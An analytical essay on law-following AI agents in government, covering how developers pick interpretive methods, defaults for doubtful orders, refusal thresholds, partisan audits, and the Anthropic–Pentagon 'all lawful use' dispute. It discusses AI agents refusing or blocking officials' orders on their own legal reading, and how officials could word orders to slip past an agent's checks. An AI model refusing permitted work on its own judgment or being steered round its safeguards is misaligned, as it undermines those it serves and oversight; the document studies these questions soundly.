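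A company that declares a method for reading the law can promise only what its tests support. Kolt and colleagues note that most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, so they would not help the company much. For example, a good score on a bar exam does not show whether an agent reads "suspects" strictly.

The benefits agency would need a test built for its own work. The developer could write several hundred orders under invented statutes, so that the agent could not have memorized the answers. In some, the statute's words and purpose would support opposite answers, as they do for Fuller's passenger asleep in the station. Lawyers who hold the declared view would answer the same questions, and the developer would count how often the agent agreed with them. It would then reword each order, add a deadline or a superior's opinion, and count how often the agent's answer changed.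 The developer would also have to check what the agent did with the payments, as well as what it wrote about the statute.

Even a good test would leave some doubt, because lawyers disagree about what a method requires. When three law-trained annotators labelled the philosophies in the Supreme Court opinions that Zheng and colleagues studied, any two chose the same label only 69 per cent of the time. A developer can't expect an agent to match "the textualist answer" more closely than textualists match one another. The developer could still report a figure that an agency can use, for example that the agent treats a suspicion about a whole town as insufficient in nine out of ten test orders, but in only six out of ten when the order mentions a deadline.

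## What the system should do when the law is unsettled

An agent can apply its declared method correctly and still be unable to tell whether an order is legal. A general instruction to obey the law does not help. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors about how AI might develop, a fictional company gives its model a few vague goals, including "assist the user" and "don't break the law". An agent ordered to stop the town's benefits could not tell whether those two goals conflicted. It would need a default for unsettled questions, and critics and defenders of law-following AI can disagree about whether any default is politically neutral.

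A default can be neutral between political parties and still favor officials over the people subject to their orders. If agents always obey orders of doubtful legality, each party benefits when it is in office. But officials gain power over claimants and protesters whichever party governs.

### Comply unless the order is manifestly illegal

Armed forces have long used a default close to this one. The *Manual for Courts-Martial United States (2024 Edition)* (2024) contains rules for American military trials that presidents have made by executive order. Under the Manual, an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and subordinates who disobey it do so at their own peril. This presumption does not cover "a patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. The Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals quoted the passage again in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).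 The Manual also gives a defence to soldiers who obey an illegal order, unless they knew it was illegal or it was what lawyers call manifestly illegal, meaning that "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

The leading case concerns Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers, including infants, at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley claimed he was following a captain's order to kill every living thing there. A military jury convicted him of murdering 22 people. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and one judge wrote that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must be presumed to know that he could not kill the villagers.

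My Lai was an easy case, and courts have done little to define the harder ones. Ghiotto found that courts had cited Calley's case only 42 times in about fifty years, and never to decide whether an order was manifestly illegal. Mark Osiel, a law professor whom Ghiotto quotes, argues that an act is not manifestly illegal if the law on it is unsettled, or if people can discover its wrongfulness "only by a trip to the library". An agent with this default would therefore obey every order that raises an unsettled legal question, including the order to stop the town's benefits.

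The best reason to accept this is that subordinates often lack information. An American court observed in 1867 that many orders are neither plainly legal nor plainly illegal, and that their legality may depend on circumstances the subordinate does not know. The official at the benefits agency may have seen confidential evidence about the fraud ring that the agent has not. Voters can also remove the government that gave the order, but they did not elect the agent or its developer.

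The default gives power to whoever issues orders, and it fails when someone supports an illegal order with a respectable legal argument. Ghiotto describes a president who loses an election, declares an insurgency, invokes the Insurrection Act, obtains a supporting memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, and orders a special forces team to kill the winner. At least three people in the chain of command would have to pass on the order or carry it out. Each would start by presuming it was lawful, under a manual issued by the president's own office, and Ghiotto thinks they might be unable to tell that it was manifestly illegal. An AI agent should do better with this order, because no recognised method of interpretation makes the killing legal, but a respectable legal argument would still work for many less extreme illegal orders.

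Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, gives a real example. In 2025 the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. According to Maurer, most experts who commented thought the strikes illegal, but a drone operator would find nothing in the Manual's account of a superior officer's lawful orders that ruled them out. The orders came through the chain of command, concerned a military mission and did not violate the operator's own rights. Maurer contrasts these orders with an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, which would be plainly illegal. An agent with this default would probably carry out the strikes but refuse to kill the survivors.

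Copying the military standard also changes its purpose. A soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful order can face five years' confinement in peacetime, and one who obeys an unlawful order can face trial for the resulting crime, so it is fair to excuse soldiers' honest mistakes about doubtful orders. Maurer points out that the category of manifestly unlawful orders matters only when a soldier has obeyed and then faces prosecution, and that it does not define the professional duty to disobey. An AI agent does not face prison, so it does not need the excuse. Military law only excuses these mistakes, but a developer that turned the excuse into an instruction would require its agents to make them.

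### Refuse unless the order is clearly legal

Reversing the presumption would make officials show they had authority before the agent acted. The official who wants to stop the town's benefits would have to find a clearer statute, obtain a court ruling or name the claimants under suspicion. This would protect people who cannot easily undo the effects of an illegal order, such as a claimant who loses her home during a month without money. It would also give officials a reason to resolve legal doubts early.

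Some legal systems put more of the risk on the person who obeys. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (2026) quotes Article 51 of the Italian Penal Code, under which someone who commits a crime on a public authority's orders is liable along with the official who gave them. The article excuses people who thought the order lawful because of a mistake of fact, but not people who misunderstood the law. It also excuses those whom the law does not allow to question the order. An Italian official who is free to question an order and doubts its legality therefore has more reason to refuse than an American soldier does.

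Refusing orders whose legality is unclear preserves the status quo, which does not always help the vulnerable. If an official orders an agent to stop payments and it refuses, the payments continue. But if a flood hits a town and an official orders emergency payments under a statute that may not cover floods, the same agent would refuse and the victims would get nothing. People who want the government to do less would probably benefit from such agents more often than people who want it to do more.

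The default also gives power to anyone who can create doubt about the law. A lobbying group could publish a serious legal argument against a programme it disliked and stop every agent working on it, without winning a case. O'Keefe and colleagues already worry about the state's capacity to act, and think that perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that requiring agents to prove themselves law-following could slow the government's adoption of AI. An agency whose agents refused every doubtful order would lose much of the benefit of adopting them.

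### Act on the AI's own best reading

An agent could comply with an order it thought was more likely legal than illegal, and refuse otherwise. It would start with no presumption for or against officials, and it could use more legal knowledge than most human subordinates have. Armed forces expect something similar from officers. Maurer notes that enlisted soldiers swear to obey the president's orders, but officers swear only to support the Constitution and discharge their duties faithfully. Mark Hertling, a retired general whom Maurer quotes, thinks this difference means officers must use independent judgment about questionable orders.

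This default gives power to whoever shaped the agent's reading of the law, so the relocation objection fully applies. The experiments on language models suggest that this influence would be hard to see, since models have leanings that nobody chose and may change their answers when someone rewords a question. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people need some way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation or merely rationalising. An agent could write an equally polished legal analysis in either case.

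Armed forces would also have to reconcile this default with their promises of human control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* reports that 54 countries have signed a declaration that military AI will always operate within a responsible human chain of command. It describes a catch-22 in which armed forces must either show that they can build ethical autonomous weapons that never refuse an order, or engineer a reliable right to refuse that is compatible with human control. A benefits agency has a milder version of the problem, because the minister must answer to the legislature for the agency's decisions even when the agent has blocked the decision the minister wanted.

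### Stand aside and leave the task to people

An agent that stands aside takes no position on whether an order is legal. It hands over the files and controls so that people can do the task if they choose. *AI 2027* suggests that AI systems could stay out of constitutional crises. If two people claim to be president, for example, few would want a company's software to decide between them.

Human officials sometimes stand aside by resigning. In a survey that Ghiotto cites, 43 per cent of officers said they would likely resign if given an order, affirmed by the Supreme Court, to detain all American citizens originally from high-risk countries. A more willing officer can replace one who resigns, so a resignation draws attention to the order without necessarily blocking it. But every copy of an AI agent would stand aside at the same time, and there might be nobody to take over.

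Suppose the town has 5,000 claimants, and the agency has three clerks who can each process 200 payments a day by hand. If the agent stops handling the town's payments on Thursday morning, the clerks can pay at most 1,200 people by Friday evening. The other 3,800 go without, so stopping carries out most of what the official ordered. If the agent instead keeps paying everyone, it has in effect refused the order. The developer has to decide what standing aside means for each task, and here that decision determines whether those 3,800 people are paid by Friday evening.

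The same problem arises on a larger scale with armed force. Davidson imagines a future in which the US military carries out orders entirely by automation and no human can veto an action as it happens. If that force stood aside during a real insurrection, the president would have no other troops to send, so standing aside would have the same effect as refusing.

Designing a country's automated forces to sit out constitutional crises would also help whoever moved first. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. If the automated forces were designed to stay out, plotters with a few loyal human soldiers would not have to stop them from intervening.

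Standing aside does deny help to plotters who depend on the agents. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that, as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. An agent that hands the task back to people partly restores this check, provided they still have reasons to resist. Besides conscience and fear of prosecution, human subordinates today have legal protection from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, as an article in Lawfare notes. Standing aside is therefore closest to neutral when a government still employs enough people to do the work, but O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents for highly automated governments, where it is least neutral.

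### Refer the question upward and wait

Maurer quotes US Army doctrine that soldiers with a complex question about an order should seek legal counsel and may ask whoever issued the order to clarify it. Maurer wants Congress to go further and require commanders to take reasonable measures to confirm that an order is lawful when there is "substantial uncertainty" about its lawfulness. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expect that future AI agents will be able to consult lawyers in hard cases.

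When there is time, this is the most attractive of the five defaults. It leaves the decision to public officials who can be held accountable for it, and gives the developer little control over the result. But it gives power to whoever answers the question. In February 2025, as Maurer recounts, the US defence secretary dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks". An agent that referred doubtful orders to their offices would then have had to rely on whoever replaced them.

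The default is weakest when an answer comes too late. Davidson includes slow and unclear chains of command among the ways that deference to people can fail. The agency's lawyers may need a week, but the agent has to pay or withhold the town's money on Friday. Under Army doctrine, soldiers who cannot get legal advice in time should use their own best judgment. An agent would also need a fallback, and people who knew the fallback could exploit it. If the agent complied while it waited, an official could send a doubtful order an hour before the deadline, and if it refused, opponents of the order could keep asking for more legal review.

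Agents might also ask too many questions. Suppose an agency's agents receive 10,000 orders a day and refer one in a hundred to its lawyers. The lawyers would have to write 100 opinions a day and might start approving orders without reading them properly.

### How sure the agent should be before it refuses

A developer can express the choice between complying and refusing as a threshold. Let p be the probability that an order is illegal, R the cost of wrongly refusing a legal order, and O the cost of wrongly obeying an illegal one. Refusing is a mistake only if the order is legal, so its expected cost is (1 − p)R. Obeying is a mistake only if the order is illegal, so its expected cost is pO. The agent should refuse when refusing has the lower expected cost:

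(1 − p)R < pO

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > R / (R + O)

If wrongly obeying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent should refuse when the order is more likely to be illegal than legal. If wrongly obeying is nine times worse than wrongly refusing, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The agent should refuse an order that has a 15 per cent chance of being illegal, even though it is probably legal.

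The formula supports acting on the agent's best reading only if wrongful refusal and wrongful obedience are equally bad, so even this policy depends on a judgment about how bad each mistake is. An agent that complies until it is 95 per cent sure that an order is illegal treats wrongful refusal as 19 times worse than wrongful obedience, and one that refuses until it is 95 per cent sure that an order is legal does the reverse.

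To use the formula on the benefits order, someone has to set R and O. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly refusing the order would let the fraud ring take another $900,000. If the developer counts only the administrative cost of paying honest claimants late, say $100,000, the threshold is 0.9. If it also counts evictions, debts and missed meals, for a total of $8.1 million, the threshold is 0.1. The statute's words do not supply these values, so the developer is again deciding how much hardship is acceptable to stop fraud.

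The developer could have the agent estimate the harm from obeying or refusing each order, but the agent would then be weighing harms much as a value-aligned agent does. A law-following agent, however, would do this mainly for orders whose legality is unclear. If an order is almost certainly legal or almost certainly illegal, the estimates would change what the agent does only if one harm is far greater than the other.

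The same calculation can include referral. If the agency's lawyers always give the right answer and waiting for it causes a loss of D, the agent should ask them when D is lower than both pO and (1 − p)R, the expected losses from obeying and refusing. If R and O are both 100 and the order is as likely to be illegal as legal, a delay is worth accepting if the loss is below 50. If the chance of illegality is only 5 per cent, the loss must be below 5. Asking is most valuable when the agent's estimate is exactly at the threshold between obeying and refusing. If the lawyers sometimes make mistakes, waiting for them is worthwhile less often.

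All of this depends on the agent's estimate of p. If an official's rewording of the order moves the estimate from 0.45 to 0.55, an agent with a threshold of 0.5 will change its decision even though the law is the same.

### Combining several methods

A developer that does not want to choose a single interpretive method could have the agent combine several. Suppose the agent estimates the probability that the benefits order is illegal under each of three methods, and gets 0.2 for textualism, 0.8 for purposivism and 0.5 for reasoning from precedent. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results. The table compares two developers that chose different weights. All the numbers are invented.

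| | Weight on textualism (0.2) | Weight on purposivism (0.8) | Weight on precedent (0.5) | Combined probability of illegality | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.44 | Stop the payments |
| Second developer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.62 | Refuse |

The developers use the same methods and threshold and agree about what each method implies, so whether the town gets its money depends only on how much weight they give each method.

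Weights matter less when the threshold is extreme. A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest estimates, which here are 0.2 and 0.8. Both agents would therefore refuse with a threshold of 0.1 and comply with a threshold of 0.9. A developer could make its choice of weights irrelevant to this order by choosing such a threshold, but that choice would then determine whether the agents comply.

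The developer's discretion in setting the weights depends on what they represent. A developer that follows the prediction approach could base them on how likely the judges who would hear the case are to use each method. If half of those judges are textualists, a weight of 0.5 on textualism has some basis, and outsiders can check it. But if the weights represent the developer's confidence that each method is correct, the developer is taking a position in the dispute between Sunstein and the originalists. Averaging three methods also gives the developer more numbers to adjust than picking one would, so a developer that wanted a certain result could look for weights that produce it and present them as a balanced compromise.

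### Refusing only when every reasonable method finds illegality

Under a unanimity rule, the agent would refuse an order only if it was illegal under every reasonable method of interpretation, so the methods would not need weights. In the invented example, the agent would obey the order to stop the payments, because the order is probably legal under textualism. American military law contains a similar idea. Under a 1995 decision that Ghiotto cites, the duty to disobey applies only when an order is to commit a crime and there is "no rational doubt" that it is unlawful.

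The unanimity rule would lead to more refusals than a rule of refusing only manifestly illegal orders, because some orders are illegal under every method although only a lawyer would notice. For example, under every recognised method of reading Congress's 1871 rule about repealed laws, repealing a repeal normally does not bring the original law back, but an ordinary person could easily think it does. An agent that followed the unanimity rule would refuse an order to enforce the original law, while one that refused only manifestly illegal orders might comply.

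The main advantage of unanimity is that the developer can no longer change the outcome by favoring textualism or purposivism. An official whose order the agent refused could not easily blame the developer's legal philosophy, because the order would also be illegal under the official's own preferred method, if that method was reasonable. The rule would still protect people against the worst orders, such as one to assassinate a political rival.

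But someone has to decide which methods are reasonable. Adding a method to the list can make refusals rarer but never more common, because the system refuses an order only if every method finds it illegal. Suppose some lawyers develop a theory that the president may disregard any statute limiting presidential control of the executive branch. If the developer adds this theory to the list, its agents will obey some orders that every older method finds illegal. If the developer leaves it out, it has judged the theory unreasonable, perhaps while the government's lawyers are relying on it. Presidents could also influence the list by appointing judges who accept the theory, eventually making it hard to call unreasonable.

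The rule also strongly favours whoever gives orders. In the National Guard cases, textualism and purposivism could each support finding the orders legal or illegal on most dates, so an agent following the rule would have sent troops to Los Angeles and Chicago unless a court order stopped it. Under the opposite rule, the agent would obey only when every reasonable method finds the order legal. It would not have sent the troops, which would have favoured the states that objected.

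A developer could use each rule for a different kind of order. It could require unanimity before refusing an order whose effects a court could later undo, and unanimity before obeying an order to use lethal force or permanently erase records. Sorting orders by whether their effects are reversible seems less partisan than ranking theories of interpretation, but people would also disagree about which effects are reversible. The official might call a month without benefits reversible because the agency could repay the money, while a claimant who had lost her home would not.

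## Who sets the method now, and who could set it instead

At present the developer decides how an agent reads the law and what it does in doubtful cases, often by leaving both to training. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents deal with law.

### What the two companies publish

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* set out a rule that a model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". OpenAI itself chose to narrow this rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which requires only that the assistant not engage in illegal activity (TheZvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through this version in detail). The change could matter at the benefits agency. If stopping the town's payments is illegal, an agent that stops them itself engages in illegal activity, but an agent that drafts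 a letter telling a clerk to stop them may only facilitate it.

Neither wording specifies a method of interpretation or a default for unsettled questions. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns law.

OpenAI tries to limit how far its models act on the company's own idea of the good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command. In the February 2025 version, the rule about law outranked instructions from businesses and users. This is fairly close to law-alignment, but OpenAI still writes the rule and trains the model to apply it.

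Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, relies more on value-alignment, with law as one ingredient. Under a clause quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The clause compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to violate antitrust law. Legitimacy overlaps with legality, but an order can be legal and still illegitimate. The constitution's tests of legitimacy are whether someone gained power by a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks, and whether the person acted openly. Under the constitution, Claude's support for checks and balances also need not depend on the law requiring them.

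Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a method for interpreting the constitution itself, but not for interpreting laws such as a benefits statute. Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, Anthropic's explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. This resembles Dworkin's approach to interpreting law.

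Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that Anthropic's constitutional language can obscure who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it. Anthropic's constitution does differ from a national one in an important way, because Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes.

### The dispute over "all lawful use"

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government tested whether a developer may limit what officials do with its model. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the department's use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the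 restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department of War that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. Amodei replied publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the term.

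On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the same time. Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published.

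The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the designation violated the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She added that the department could still choose another supplier.

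The federal appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to take over "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, in the plain meaning of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

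According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. The judges therefore disagreed partly over how much the problem Congress was trying to solve should narrow the meaning of a broad word.

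The majority's reading might also cover law-following AI, because a developer that trains an agent to refuse illegal orders is training it not to perform certain tasks. The developer could reply that its agent adds no limits beyond those already in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case for the designation, had complained of terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". But the reply works only if the department accepts the agent's reading of the law.

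On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

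### Agreement on "lawful" without agreement on who decides

Anthropic's two restrictions went beyond the law, so the dispute was mostly about value-alignment. A law-following agent would have carried out every lawful order, which is what Hegseth demanded. But even if the two sides had agreed on "all lawful uses", they could still have disagreed about what the phrase allowed.

Anthropic and the department already agreed about part of it. In February, the radio station WFMD reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and called such surveillance illegal. If everyone had agreed on what counted as mass surveillance, Anthropic's ban on it would not have prevented anything the department wanted to do.

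Suppose the department buys a million Americans' phone-location records from a data broker and orders an agent to work out who attended a protest. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Lawyers disagree about whether the government also needs a warrant when it buys the records. The words "all lawful uses" permit the order only if the department's lawyers are right that it doesn't, and nothing in those words specifies who decides that question. The department decides if the agent accepts its view, but if the agent applies its own reading, the developer's training has a large influence, at least until a court rules.

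Naming the forbidden uses in the contract does not avoid this problem, because the parties still have to interpret the contract. The appeals court mentioned a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the court thought the dispute had left the department unsure how the model would perform. Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a military commander would understandably not want to call a supplier during an operation to ask what a contract means.

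The same wording may spread to civilian agencies. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) describes draft contract rules from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The draft, which became public in March 2026, would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". If the benefits agency bought its agent on those terms, the official could argue that the agent's refusal to stop the town's payments breached the licence. The developer could answer that an illegal order has no lawful purpose, and the two would again be arguing about the benefits statute.

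Allison-Hope and Levine argue that companies should apply international human rights standards instead. They say that national laws can fall short of those standards, that some governments show they do not intend to obey their own laws, and that a company which accepts "all lawful use" in the United States will find it harder to resist worse governments elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt that legality is enough. But human rights treaties also contain broad terms, and a company that enforced the treaties against a government would have to interpret those terms.

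### Publishing the method and committing to it

The simplest reform leaves the choice with the developer but requires the developer to explain it. A company could publish its test results along with its agent's interpretive method, its default for unsettled questions and the values behind its threshold for refusal, giving reasons for each of these choices. OpenAI has already done something similar for its general rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported early results on how well the company's models adhered to the Model Spec's principles.

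Publication would partly meet Hendrycks's condition that those who interpret the law be open to democratic criticism. Journalists could ask why the agent counts a missed rent payment as a small harm, and a legislature could respond with a statute. The developer would keep all its discretion but could no longer use it unnoticed. Publication would also help officials who want to evade the agent's checks, since anyone who knows the threshold can word an order to fall just below it. That risk seems worth taking for the method and the default, which people affected by the agent's decisions need to know, but the developer could keep the individual test questions secret.

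A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that a company that publishes its rules voluntarily can later start keeping the true version secret without breaking any commitment, unless it has promised to keep publishing its full rules. The commenter also wants companies to publish the rules for models they use only internally. Otherwise, a company could publish a careful method for the agents it sells while its lobbying department uses an agent with a different method.

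The developer could make a stronger promise by fixing the method before any dispute arises. It could announce that any change takes effect only after a delay, for example 90 days, and never applies to an order that officials have already given. If the order about the town arrived on Wednesday, nobody at the company could switch the agent to purposivism by Friday. The developer would still choose the original method, but would have to do so before knowing which official or town would benefit. The delay would need an exception for court rulings, because an agent that waited 90 days to follow a Supreme Court decision would not be following the law.

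Committing early can also lock in mistakes. TheZvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft. The same is true of any interpretive method a company writes for its agents now. Having changes take effect after a few months seems a reasonable compromise, since the company could still correct errors but couldn't change the method in time to decide a particular case.

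The commitment would also have to cover how the model behaves. Anthropic told the California court that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. A new model may read "suspects" more loosely than its predecessor, even if the published method has not changed. The developer should therefore run the same tests on each new model and report any change before an agency installs the model.

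Committing to limits in advance can reassure people who fear that a developer will favour its friends, but not those who think the developer has no right to set limits at all. The Anthropic dispute is an example. The department's terms had always contained the two restrictions, so they were not a reaction to any particular operation, and Amodei stressed that the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Hegseth still called the restrictions an attempt to seize a veto.

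### Auditing refusals with the parties swapped

An auditor can test whether an agent favours one political party by giving it pairs of orders that differ only in which party is on each side. In one version of the benefits order, a Republican administration stops payments to a town that votes Democratic, and in the other the parties change places. The statute, the fraud ring and the official's wording stay the same, so an agent that reads only the law should give the same answer to both.

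Suppose the auditor tries 400 pairs and the agent gives matching answers in 370. In 21 of the other 30, it refuses only the Republican order, and in 9 it refuses only the Democratic order. Some mismatches are normal, because models are not fully consistent. But if party made no difference, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 4 times in 100. The auditor would have some evidence of bias and good reason to test more pairs.

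This kind of audit would be useful because it doesn't require agreement on the right legal answer. Textualists and purposivists can both accept that the answer should not depend on the president's party. The developer could still choose the method and the default, but would find it much harder to use the agent for partisan ends. An outside auditor would make the result more credible, especially if the company never saw the pairs in advance.

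But the test can miss a lot. An agent that obeyed every order would pass perfectly, although it would give officials enormous power. Parties also tend to give different orders. Suppose one party more often sends troops into cities, while the other more often spends money under old emergency statutes. An agent that obeys doubtful deployments but refuses doubtful spending would help the first party, even though it would treat both orders in every matched pair alike. The auditor should therefore also compare how the agent handles different types of order, though deciding which types are comparable itself takes political judgment.

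An auditor would need a record of real refusals as well as invented cases, and the developer may not have such a record. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts to Claude. Only the department could show an auditor which orders Claude had refused, and it might have reasons to keep some of those orders secret.

### Letting the agency choose

The developer could instead offer several methods and defaults and let the body that deploys the agent choose among them. This would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, since a minister who chose a textualist agent would have to defend the choice to the legislature. Companies already adjust their models for governments. Anthropic's terms for the department were less restrictive than its commercial terms, and the company built separate models, Claude Gov, for national security work. When its commercial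 model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the agency to allow them.

Most of the discretion would then move to the agency, but the developer would still decide which methods to offer, how well each one works, and what happens if the agency doesn't choose. An overworked procurement office might accept the preselected method.

Agencies might also choose different methods. If the benefits agency picked purposivism and the housing agency picked textualism, their agents could read the same statutory phrase differently for a claimant who depended on both. A greater danger is that officials would choose a method to get a particular order carried out. An official whose textualist agent refused to stop the payments could switch it to purposivism, repeat the order, and switch it back afterward. To prevent this, the agency would need to register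 its choice publicly and wait as long as a careful developer would before changing it.

Even with that safeguard, the agency would choose how to read the statute that limits its own powers. This may be acceptable for routine benefits decisions, because claimants can go to court and the agency can repay them if it loses. It is much harder to accept when an army chooses how its AI agents read the law on domestic deployments.

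### Rules from a legislature

A legislature can choose the method for every agency at once. In *Federal Rules of Statutory Interpretation* (2002), the law professor Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz argued that the US Congress has the power to tell courts how to interpret federal statutes, and that it should adopt a code of interpretive rules, much as the federal courts have codes of evidence and procedure. Australia's interpretation statute already sets a general method. A statute for AI agents could be more specific, because it could also cover what an agent does before any court has ruled.

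For instance, Congress could require an agent in a federal benefits agency to follow the rulings of the appeals court for the claimant's region and, where that court has not ruled, to predict how it would. If the agent estimated a 20 to 80 per cent chance that an order was illegal, it would have to ask the agency's lawyers. If they did not answer before a payment was due, the agent would have to make the payment. Under that statute, the town would get its money on Friday unless the lawyers approved the order in time. Congress, not the developer, would have decided how much fraud to tolerate to protect honest claimants.

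Rosenkranz had to answer the objection that Congress would be intruding on judges' work. Rules for AI agents largely avoid that objection, since judges could still interpret statutes as they liked and overturn the agents' decisions. But a president might object instead, because the rules would bind the executive's tools. Congress would also have a weaker case for telling agents how to read the Constitution. Rosenkranz wrote about statutes, and if Congress could prescribe how agents read constitutional limits, it could loosen the limits on itself.

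The developer would still have to interpret the statute to train the agent on it. For example, someone must decide whether the agent may count an unpublished decision when it predicts how the regional court would rule. The whole scheme also depends on the agent's 20 per cent meaning one order in five, and the developer would influence whether it does. But a court or regulator could correct the developer on either point, because the statute would supply a standard.

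Passing such a statute is the harder problem, because legislators who cannot agree on how judges should read laws may not agree on how agents should. They could start with the default, which divides them along different lines. For example, a senator who distrusts purposivism might still want agents to keep paying pensions while lawyers argue over what the law means.

### Certification and approval by Congress

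A public body could also test and certify agents before agencies use them. Governments already vet AI this way for security. Before the dispute, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process, and the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. A legal certifier could test agents on invented statutes, as a careful developer would.

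Certification would give much of the choice of method to whoever wrote the answer key. If the certifier counted only textualist answers as correct, it would in effect require textualism. It could avoid this by grading only the cases on which a panel of lawyers with different methods agreed, and checking the agent's answers to the rest for consistency. The developer would then keep its discretion in the unsettled cases, where it matters most, but the certifier could still reject agents that changed their reading of the law to suit whoever gave the order.

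Making the certifier independent would be difficult in the United States. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners who exercise executive power, so a president who disliked a certifier's standards could replace its members. Congress could instead turn to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which could probably test agents and publish the results. The office probably could not issue binding licences, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

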